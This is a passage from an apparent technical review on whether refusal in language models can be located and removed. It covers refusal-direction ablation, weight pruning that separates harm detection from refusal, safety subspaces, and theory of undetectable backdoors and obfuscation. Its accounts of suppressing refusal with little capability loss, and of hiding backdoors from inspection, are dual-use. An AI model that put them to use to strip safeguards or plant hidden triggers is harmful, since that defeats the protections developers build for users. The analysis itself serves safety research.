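The third ablation does not show redundancy, however. Suppose that layer 12 alone produces the refusal signal. The signal passes through the residual stream to layer 13, and if the directions at the two layers are similar, the ablation removes it there before it reaches later layers. Leaving layer 12 out of the ablation would then make no difference, even though it was the only source. To test for redundancy, one would block what layer 12 writes, leave every other layer alone, and check whether the model still refuses.

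Interventions at a single layer are more informative. Llama still refused most disguised harmful requests after Mohammad and Bayazıt's ablation at one middle layer, perhaps because later layers partly restored the signal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusal direction from the output of layer 16, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests unexpectedly rose from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. These responses were all fluent, and removing random directions had no effect.

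The direction clearly matters, but removing it at one layer didn't stop refusal. One possible reason is that removal sets the activation's position along the direction to zero, which need not be a neutral value. If activations for answered requests normally have a negative value there, setting it to zero pushes them towards refusal. A different ablation edited OLMo-3's weights so that they no longer wrote to the refusal direction, and this eliminated all its refusals. One failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that the signal is distributed, because another way of removing the same direction may stop refusal.

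### Dormant features

Networks can also compensate for damage. For example, when a researcher removes one attention head, another may become active. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such compensation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, the researchers searched for a small set of sparse autoencoder features whose ablation made the model stop refusing. They found such sets for about 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Together the sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

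Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts in question. Ablating an inactive feature should have no effect, since it only replaces zero with zero. Yet when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts it worked on fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that ablating the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and keep the refusal going.

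This is the best evidence of redundancy in these two models, but it is less clear what the dormant features do. In Llama, 74% of them became active on fixed tokens that come with every prompt, nearly all on the marker that begins the text. That marker comes before the request and can't contain anything about it, so a feature that is active there can't be a backup detector of harm. The feature could push the model towards refusal through later tokens, whatever the user asked, or its activation could be a side effect of damaging the network in many places at once. Automatically written descriptions of the dormant features often mentioned punctuation and programming syntax, which gives the second explanation some support.

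Steering also gave the first explanation some support, at least in Gemma. When the researchers forced the dormant features on at the first token and asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful. At higher feature values, it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no", which are hard to interpret.

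The number of features is also weak evidence about the number of directions. Prakash and colleagues selected candidate features by how closely their directions matched a single refusal direction. If a thousand features all push partly along one direction, removing that direction removes the relevant part of each, which is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' result. The count also depends on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

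### Many heads writing to a few dimensions

Refusal in OLMo-3 is more clearly distributed among the components that produce it. Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much each attention head writes along the refusal direction at the template token where refusal is determined, correcting for how much it writes along comparable directions. One head in layer 16 accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten heads for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. One of the top ten pushed against refusal.

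Those percentages cover attention only. The other main part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token position separately. The perceptrons contributed 38% of everything written along the refusal direction at that token, and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the writing was also distributed.

All of this output goes into a very narrow space. To measure how narrow, Reblitz-Richardson used the participation ratio,

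$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th of their main directions of variation. If activations vary equally along $n$ directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is $n$. If nearly all the variation is along one direction, it is close to 1. In OLMo-3 the ratio at the decision token was 14.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. It was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. Among the words of the request, OLMo-3's ratio was above 40.

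The narrowness is partly expected, because a template token's activation varies only with what the model has carried forward from the request. The 15 or so dimensions also don't all relate to refusal, because the same token has to carry everything else the model needs to begin its reply.

Refusal would therefore look distributed in a search for the responsible heads and compact in a search at the decision token. Both descriptions are correct, but the second matters more for the argument about a findable weak point. Intervening on the activations doesn't require identifying the 67 heads, since their contributions have already been added together by the time the model uses them.

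The sixty-seven heads might also all be passing on one signal from an earlier layer. If so, the cause would be compact even though the writing is distributed. The calculation measures what each head writes and doesn't test what happens when a head is removed. Reblitz-Richardson examined the top ten heads and found little sign of a shared signal. What each head read had a cosine similarity of at most 0.26 with the harm direction, and none simply copied that direction forward. The heads may be reading different evidence about the request, or a shared signal that the harm direction doesn't capture.

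A compact signal can still be hard to notice. OLMo-3's refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth for variance when compared with random directions that follow the same pattern of variation. A researcher who looked only for the largest differences between activations would probably miss it. It is much easier to find using prompts labelled as refused or answered, which anyone who can run the model can produce.

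### A failed search in GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS-20B is the strongest apparent exception to the single-direction result. Reblitz-Richardson tested three directions on held-out refusals. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of the refusals while leaving the text coherent. The direction from the last token of the model's written reasoning reversed none. A direction averaged over all of the reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only because it turned the output into nonsense, so that result is not evidence about refusal in particular.

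Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that refusal in GPT-OSS is distributed. The result shows that the usual method can fail on a capable open-weight model, but three unsuccessful candidates don't rule out a direction that would work. The test also didn't cover combinations of directions. If GPT-OSS had a cone of refusal directions with, say, four dimensions, removing one of them might leave refusal almost intact, even though the signal would be confined to four dimensions among thousands.

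The choice of prompts can also decide whether a search succeeds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports in its appendix on two directions for Gemma-2-9B, computed from different selections of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same dataset. Removing the first direction reversed 2% of refusals in a mixed test, and removing the second reversed 76%. Someone who had tried only the first direction would have reached the same conclusion about Gemma that Reblitz-Richardson reached about GPT-OSS.

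The same appendix weakens one of that paper's arguments. The paper's main text says that removing a direction derived from an equal mix of all eleven kinds of refusal reversed 70 to 87% of refusals in three models, and treats this as evidence of a shared core. But the appendix lists those figures under other selections of prompts, and equal mixes averaged only 27 to 46%. The different kinds of refusal may still share a component, but a simple average over many of them often fails to isolate it.

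GPT-OSS may also differ because its written reasoning can change its decision. Its refusal may therefore depend on many tokens, since the model could detect the harm at any of them. A direction found at one token might matter there but have little influence on later reasoning. Refusal would then be distributed over the steps of the reasoning, even if the signal at each step were compact.

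## Can harm recognition and refusal be removed separately?

If refusal depends on recognising harm, a model that can no longer recognise harm should also stop refusing. Removing a direction from the activations is a poor way to test this, because the same direction may carry both the harm signal and the refusal signal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues instead looked for small sets of weights that each support one ability, set them to zero, and checked which other abilities remained.

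They compared four abilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B:

| Ability | What the model receives | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful answers | A harmful request | Willingness and usefulness of the reply, from 0 to 1 |
| Refusing | A harmful request | Share of replies with phrases such as "I cannot" |
| Explaining harm | The request, with an instruction to analyse why it is harmful | Quality of the explanation, from 1 to 5 |
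| Detecting harm | A harmful or harmless request, with the question "Is this harmful?" | Share of correct yes-or-no answers |

A model may refuse even to discuss a harmful request, which can hide the other abilities. The researchers therefore supplied the opening words of the reply for some measurements.

### Which weights support an ability?

To find the weights behind harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmful answers and computed the loss $L$, which is lower the more probable the model finds the answer. They scored each weight $w$ by

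$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(w)$, so a weight with a large negative score helps produce the answer. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed about 40,000 to 80,000 of the model's 8 billion weights, or 0.0005 to 0.001%.

Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The method also doesn't separate every ability from the rest of the model. When the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge, harmful answering declined in proportion.

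The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of weights they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Every pair of sets for different abilities scored below 0.033. If two sets are the same size, an index of 0.033 means they share about 6.4% of their weights. That is a small part of each set, but thousands of times more than two random sets this small would share.

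However, one ability can depend on another even if the two use separate weights. One set of weights might compute a harmfulness signal that a second set, with no weights in common, turns into a refusal. Refusal would then still depend on the first set. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge such indirect dependence, since removing the weights for one ability sometimes impaired another.

### The logic of a double dissociation

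The reasoning behind the experiment comes from the study of brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that damage to one area may impair one function and spare another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. Researchers take this pattern, called a double dissociation, as evidence that the two functions are relatively independent. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

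Showing that one ability can be lost without the other is much weaker evidence that they are separate than showing it in both directions. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, and one needs 80% of it and the other 40%. Losing half of the resource stops the harder task and spares the easier one, even though they differ only in difficulty. But no amount of damage to that resource could stop the easier task and spare the harder one.

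Orgad and colleagues found that they could reduce a model's harmful answers without reducing its refusals, and vice versa. Removing the harmful-answer weights from Llama lowered its score for harmful answers from 0.55 to 0.04, while its refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Removing the refusal weights lowered the refusal rate to 6%, and the model then gave harmful answers with an average score of 0.73. Qwen showed the same pattern.

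Refusing and giving harmful answers are close to opposites, though, so a single mechanism that increases one while reducing the other could produce this result. To address this, the researchers also tested the models after disabling refusal. On held-out requests, removing the harmful-answer weights still lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The weights therefore do more than suppress refusal, although about half of the ability to give harmful answers remained in this harder test.

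Training seems to create much of this separation. In OLMo-3-7B with refusal disabled, removing weights cut harmful answers by 38.5% in the version that had only learned from example replies, and by 94.1% after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Both results allowed a loss of up to 0.10 in trivia accuracy. The later version had also had more training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

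Even a double dissociation does not prove that there are separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work showing that distributed networks can produce double dissociations without having separable components. The important pair for the argument about a findable weak point is detection and refusal, and the results for that pair are less clear-cut.

### A model that refuses what it calls harmless

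Before the researchers removed any weights, Qwen classified 99% of the harmful requests as harmful. After they removed its detection weights, it classified none of them as harmful, but it still refused 81% of them when given the requests directly, down from 100%.

At face value, this model refuses harmful requests without recognising that they are harmful. Its refusals would then have to depend on something else, such as alarming words or a separate harm signal. Suppressing the signal used to detect harm would therefore do little to stop them.

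The main reason for doubt is that Qwen now answered "No" to everything. It gave that answer for 99% of the harmful requests and all of the harmless ones. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.00 + 1.00) = 0.5,$$

the same as for a system that can only say "No". Qwen may have lost its information about harm and fallen back on a default answer. Or it may have kept the information and lost the ability to express it by answering "Yes".

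The method could easily have caused the second kind of damage. It selects weights that help the model give its usual reply, which is "Yes" when the question is about a harmful request. It could therefore select weights that carry an existing harm signal to the word "Yes" just as easily as weights that help compute the signal.

Qwen's other answers also suggest that it kept some information about harm. When the researchers supplied the opening words, its explanations of why requests were harmful still scored 4.5 out of 5, down from 5.0. This is weak evidence at best, because Qwen was told that each request was harmful, so it had to identify the danger but not decide whether there was one. Without the opening words, Qwen refused 66% of these prompts, up from 1%, so something in them was still triggering refusal.

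The removal also affected questions unrelated to harm. Qwen's trivia accuracy barely changed, but its average score on six other standard tests fell from 0.66 to 0.51. One of these tests consists of yes-or-no questions, and another asks whether one sentence follows from another. If those two tests accounted for the whole decline, their scores would have fallen by 0.45 on average, about what an accurate model would lose by giving the same answer every time. Orgad and colleagues report only the average across all six tests, so the cause could also be broader damage.

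### Reporting harm and representing it

A model represents harm if its activations carry information about whether a request is harmful, in a form that later layers can use. It reports harm if it answers correctly when asked whether a request is harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested reporting, whereas *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* defines recognition by whether a linear probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts, and measures support for refusal separately.

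Harm recognition can be removed without removing refusal, even when both depend on the same signal. Suppose a signal $h$ equals 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The model answers "Yes" to the detection question if $a h > 0.5$ and refuses a direct request if $b h > 0.5$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. Setting $a$ to zero makes the model classify every request as harmless, but it still refuses every harmful one. Destroying $h$ would stop both the "Yes" answers and the refusals.

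Qwen's result looks like the loss of $a$, but it would look the same if the model had two harm signals, one for answering questions and one for refusing, and the removal had destroyed only the first. The removal cannot have destroyed a harm signal on which most refusals depend, because most refusals continued.

*SafeDepth* (2026) adds to the evidence that a model can represent harm without acting on it. A model represented 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous at layer 20 but still gave harmful answers to them. A model's judgement can also worsen while the information behind it remains. When Reblitz-Richardson removed Llama's refusal direction, the model's moral judgement got worse, but newly trained probes could still read moral content from its activations with perfect accuracy.

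Orgad and colleagues did not probe the altered Qwen's activations. The obvious next step would be to check whether a harmfulness direction from the original model still separates harmful from harmless requests in the altered one. Llorente-Saguer did this with models whose refusal direction had been edited out, and the original harmfulness direction still worked. If it also worked in the altered Qwen, the removal must have damaged something after the harm signal. Another test would be to give the model two requests and ask whether the first or the second is more dangerous. A model that had only lost the ability to say "Yes" should still choose correctly.

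### Removing refusal also changes detection

For detection and refusal to be doubly dissociated, removing refusal would have to leave detection intact. It didn't in either model. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal in two ways, one of which took out about 2,600 times as many weights as the other:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Calls harmful requests harmful | Calls harmless requests harmful |
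|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unaltered | 85% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama, smaller removal | 6% | 99% | 39% |
| Llama, larger removal | 11% | 99% | 63% |
| Qwen, unaltered | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, smaller removal | 4% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen, larger removal | 19% | 18% | 12% |

Llama became too ready to call requests harmful, and Qwen became too reluctant. After the smaller removal, both models' answers still depended strongly on whether the request was harmful, so the removal may have mostly shifted the threshold for saying "Yes". The larger removal did more damage to Qwen, which then labeled harmful requests as harmful only slightly more often than it did harmless ones.

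Removing refusal led Qwen to classify fewer requests as harmful but led Llama to classify more. If the refusal signal also pushes a model towards answering "Yes" when asked whether a request is harmful, that would explain the Qwen result but not the Llama one. The refusal weights may instead affect several computations that differ between the models.

After the larger removal, the average score for Qwen's explanations also fell, from 5.0 to 2.4, and some of its reasons were absurd. It said that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and it objected to a request about attacking websites partly because of the cost. The model still wrote fluently, so this wasn't a general loss of language.

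The weight sets from the two refusal removals are also hard to compare because their sizes differ so much. In Llama they overlapped by only 0.02%, which Orgad and colleagues describe as near zero. But one set is 2,600 times larger than the other, so their Jaccard index couldn't exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If 0.02% is a Jaccard index, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one, and the two methods may have found much more of the same mechanism than the percentage suggests.

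### A narrow band of layers for refusal

Orgad and colleagues also tested where in the network the important weights are. They took the larger set of refusal weights and removed only those in a continuous run of layers. They looked for the shortest run that brought the score for harmful answers within 0.05 of the score from removing the whole set.

Five of Llama's 32 layers were enough, while Qwen2.5-14B needed six of 48 and Qwen2.5-32B needed seven of 64. These runs make up 11 to 16% of each model's layers, well below the 25% limit the researchers had set in advance for calling a mechanism localised.

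Harmful answering had no such location. In Llama, the shortest successful run found was 16 consecutive layers, half of the model. The best run of eight layers lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61, while the full removal lowered it to 0.35. In the two Qwen models, half of the layers were not enough.

The refusal result supports a gate at a particular depth, but it doesn't show that the gate is small in every sense. The run of layers was short, but the weights came from the larger set, so there may have been many of them. The search also stops once it finds one successful run, and others might also work. If refusal needs several steps in sequence, breaking any one of them would stop it.

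The search also doesn't locate the harmfulness signal, because the researchers ran it for refusal and for harmful answers but not for harm detection. A gate in a few layers could depend on a signal that many earlier layers jointly produce.

### Can the signal be suppressed harmlessly?

The argument for a findable weak point holds only if someone can suppress a harmfulness signal without ruining the model. The clearest evidence against this comes from Llama. As Orgad and colleagues removed more of Llama's harm-detection weights, its detection accuracy, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together until all three collapsed. They found no setting that removed detection alone, so they left detection out of the comparison for Llama.

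This failure might be due to the method, since removing individual weights could do widespread damage that removing a single direction would not. But the failure does show that detection is harder to isolate in Llama than harmful answering or refusal, which the same procedure could target.

Removing Llama's explanation weights had a more selective effect, but it also failed to turn refusals into useful answers. The model still answered trivia questions coherently and about as accurately as before. On harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 85% to 23%, but the coherence of its replies was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score for harmful answers was 0.03.

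Suppressing refusal did much less damage. After the smaller removal, trivia accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.67 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The damage was mainly to the models' judgements and explanations of harm, which most general tests don't measure. Someone could therefore exploit the refusal mechanism without ruining the models, but the experiments don't show that the same is true of the harmfulness signal.

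Interventions meant to make a model safer also have drawbacks. Removing Llama's harmful-answer weights raised its refusal rate on a set of harmless questions about financial advice from 2% to 70%. Some of those weights apparently also limit refusals on topics close to those the model has learned to decline.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked more broadly whether safety training changes a model's weights in directions that are specific to safety. They ranked the directions of change in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the largest change to the smallest. If the largest directions are specific to safety, later training on harmful examples should interact with them differently from training on harmless material such as mathematics.

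The researchers trained each model on either harmful examples or maths problems, then kept only the part of the resulting change that lay along the top safety-training directions. Both kinds of training were more effective this way than when the researchers kept an equal number of random directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave a maths accuracy of 53%, compared with 50% for random directions, and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.66. The differences are small, but they suggest that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general.

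Removing the same directions didn't separate harmful from useful learning either. When the training data mixed 80% maths with 20% harmful examples, removing the part of the learning along the safety-training directions reduced both maths accuracy and harmfulness.

Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of different changes directly. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, their overlap is

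$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Safety training and harmful training push behaviour in opposite ways, so one might expect them to change the same part of the network. But the overlap between them was never the largest of the pairs compared. In the standard chat models, harmful training overlapped most with maths training.

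The activations gave a similar result. The main directions for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths problems.

This comparison covers the directions along which activations vary most, so it could easily miss a low-variance refusal signal like the one in OLMo-3.

The results are also compatible with those of Orgad and colleagues. A few thousand weights scattered across a large matrix need not line up with any of its main directions of change, so a search for such directions could miss them. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, and they accept that steering can control refusal in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own subspace, which persists through further training and which a developer could edit without affecting anything else. Someone who wants to suppress refusal in one published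 model doesn't need a subspace that persists through further training, because the model's weights stay the same until that person changes them.

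## Can a network hide the condition it acts on?

The searches described so far each examined a particular trained model, so they can't settle whether the condition can be found in every possible network. A single counterexample would refute that general claim. The two-sign example is not one, because its condition became readable as soon as the network computed it. Theoretical computer scientists have studied stronger forms of hiding through backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on all others.

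In that literature, the attacker hides a condition and the defender looks for it. The mathematics is the same for refusal, but the developer would be hiding the condition and someone who wants to suppress refusals would be looking for it.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat the problem as a game about functions that turn each input into a 0 or a 1:

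1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must work out which.

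The defender sees the function's full description (for a network, all its weights) and can also see its outputs on fresh inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. Guessing wins half the time, and a class is defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. The attacker also has to choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$. Suppose the class contains every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw $x^*$ first could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because in both they would almost always see a function that outputs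 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated input.

### Defending by learning

A defender with unlimited computing time can try to learn what the original function would have output on a suspicious input. They collect a sample of inputs with the received function's outputs, fit a new function from the class to these examples, and use it to predict the output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the received function's output, they flag the input as a trigger.

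The samples must be small enough to miss most of the inputs where $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, but large enough for the new function to predict well. The size needed to predict well depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, the class of rules that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise has a VC dimension of 1. Such rules can give a single number either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

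Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with a large VC dimension $d$, the defender's best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ is a quantity proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$ up to constant factors. The defender wins reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. In the proof, each sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, that is about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

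No strategy can do much better, because the attacker can use $d$ inputs for which the class allows every possible labeling. If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over them, flipping one label affects a fraction $1/d$ of the inputs, and the other labels don't reveal the change.

According to the Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore cover only triggers much rarer than one input in eight billion. This is a worst-case bound, and learning often works better in practice.

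The learner in this proof takes exponential time, so it is useless for large inputs. An efficient defence must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Christiano and colleagues show that such a defence exists for every class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. For these classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples and, with high probability, produce a function with a small error rate. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the exponential-time learner, and the rest of the proof still holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

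Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves at least that deep together receive at most about one in a million. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random trigger would rarely reach one in the original. So the defender can flag any input that reaches a deep leaf, without learning anything about the tree's other outputs.

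Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer. It resembles the searches for refusal inside chat models more closely than the learning defence does. But it relies on the simple structure of decision trees, and no comparable defence exists for networks in general.

### Conditions that inspection cannot reveal

Some classes are too rich for any efficient defence, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The most important assumption is about obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this: if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

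Christiano and colleagues apply this to Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, both exist. The attacker can produce an original and a backdoored circuit that differ on only one input. Even when given that input and the complete circuit, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the circuit is backdoored.

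*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) proves that if Boolean circuits can be obfuscated, so can neural networks. In the paper's setting, a company trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release. No efficient test of the weights can then distinguish a network with a backdoor from one without. Both networks must be obfuscated, however, so anyone who received either would know that its weights were unreadable. The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

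Under these assumptions, a network can contain a condition that no efficient inspection of its weights reveals, so the claim that such conditions can be found does not hold for every possible network.

A more powerful computer might still detect such a backdoor, because obfuscation protects only against efficient algorithms. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for one kind of network, a dishonest trainer can produce weights with almost the same probability distribution as honest ones. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the most that the two distributions can differ in the probability they assign to any event. When $n$ is 10,000 times $m$, it is about 1%, so even unlimited computation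 would give a test only a slight advantage over guessing.

The result requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. Chat models normally train their first layer. The secret also works differently from a refusal trigger, because it lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. The theorem therefore shows that weights can look statistically normal and still contain a secret, but not that a refusal condition could be hidden this way.

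### Harmful requests are not a secret trigger

These theorems concern triggers that are rare and known to few people. In the circuit result, the backdoor affects one input out of $2^n$, where $n$ is the input length in bits. For 100-bit inputs, that is about one in $10^{30}$, so random testing would almost certainly never find it.

Researchers publish collections of harmful requests, anyone can write more, and the model's refusals show which ones it treats as harmful. Someone looking for the condition therefore knows that it exists and has many examples of requests that meet it and requests that don't. They can compare the model's activations on the two sets, as the experiments on refusal did.

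The positive theorem doesn't apply to refusal either. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and $f$ answers everything while $f^*$ refuses harmful requests. The two disagree on 1% of inputs, far more than the theorem allows for a large network. A sample of 200,000 requests would include about 2,000 refusals, so a new function trained on it would also learn to refuse.

Having examples of harmful and harmless requests does not guarantee that a search inside the network will succeed. The two kinds of request must produce different activations, but in an obfuscated network those differences might be unreadable to any efficient probe through most of the computation. Obfuscation can't hide the difference in the output, because the program has to behave as before. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of a program that prints its author's credit card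 number when someone enters 0, which it would still do after any amount of obfuscation.

In the same way, a chat model might hide its harmfulness signal and its gate, but not the refusal signal at the output. Suppressing that signal would help an attacker only if the network could still produce the answer.

### Hiding is not the same as making permanent

A condition that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. In a lecture on the subject, Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, illustrates the method with a calculator that is wrong on a few unknown sums. To add 595 and 1,431 safely, choose a random number $r$ and compute

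$$(595+r)+(1431-r).$$

We can repeat this with new values of $r$ and take the most common answer. This corrects the error without locating it, even if someone has tampered with the sum 595 + 1,431 in particular, because the calculator never has to compute that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct outputs are close to certain kinds of function, including linear and polynomial ones. In the basic linear case, the correction needs no new labelled examples, and the number of model runs does not grow with the number of input coordinates. Their method works only if the model is accurate on most inputs and the correct outputs have a known mathematical structure.

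Refusal does not fit these requirements. Answers to requests don't follow a simple algebraic rule, and a model that refuses harmful requests withholds a whole category of answers rather than a few scattered ones. But the distinction between finding and removing still applies, because fine-tuning stopped Zhao and colleagues' models from refusing while leaving their harmfulness signal largely in place.

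By contrast, anyone can see that an encrypted file needs a key, but knowing this doesn't help them open it. To make refusal similarly hard to remove, a developer would have to protect the answers themselves, as the fused design does in its extreme form.

### What a fused design would need

In an example paraphrased from Barak, someone going on holiday wants a colleague to be able to read only their encrypted emails about one project. They write a program that contains their secret key, decrypts each email, and displays it only if it mentions the project. The colleague could copy the key out of the code or delete the check, unless the program were obfuscated strongly enough to make both infeasible. A language model protected this way would contain dangerous knowledge that nobody could extract without meeting the model's condition for answering.

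The most natural standard for such protection is virtual black-box security. It requires that an attacker who has the obfuscated program's code can't efficiently learn anything they couldn't also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001, Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs whose source code an attacker can recover from the code of any version that behaves the same way, but can't efficiently recover just by running the program.

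That result leaves open whether many other programs could have this protection. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, an average-case form of virtual black-box security is impossible for many families of programs when the attacker has some additional information. These include all families of pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Together, the two results rule out a general tool that would give any model this protection, though neither is specifically about language models.

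Indistinguishability obfuscation avoids the 2001 impossibility result because it provides a weaker guarantee. It would completely protect a model's knowledge if the model refused every dangerous request from everyone. Such a model behaves exactly like one that never learned the dangerous answers and refuses the same requests. If the two are the same size, their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, so no efficient attacker could extract the knowledge from either. But the developer might as well publish the model that never learned the answers. Barak raises the same puzzle about the email program, since its author could use a version without the key if one existed.

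Obfuscation is more useful if some of the program's answers depend on the secret. Cryptographers have shown by a less direct argument that indistinguishability obfuscation makes the email program possible. But a chat model's user can reword a request as often as they like, while the colleague can't change what the encrypted emails say. Obfuscation preserves a model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so an obfuscated model would answer the same disguised requests as the original. Protecting the answers would therefore also require a gate that is hard to get past by rewording.

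Obfuscation also takes far too much time and space at present. Barak reports that an early implementation turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes. More recently, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter article on a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, reported that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and 50 gigabytes. For comparison, the unobfuscated weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

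*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its design makes one stage of indistinguishability obfuscation at least $2^{118}$ times faster than before. But another stage now takes up nearly all of the running time, and the security proof needs a new assumption. The paper still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical. One 2026 goal in the team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, is obfuscation at 64 bits or more. If that refers to the length of the input, 64 bits can encode fewer than four tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

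### Does ordinary training hide conditions?

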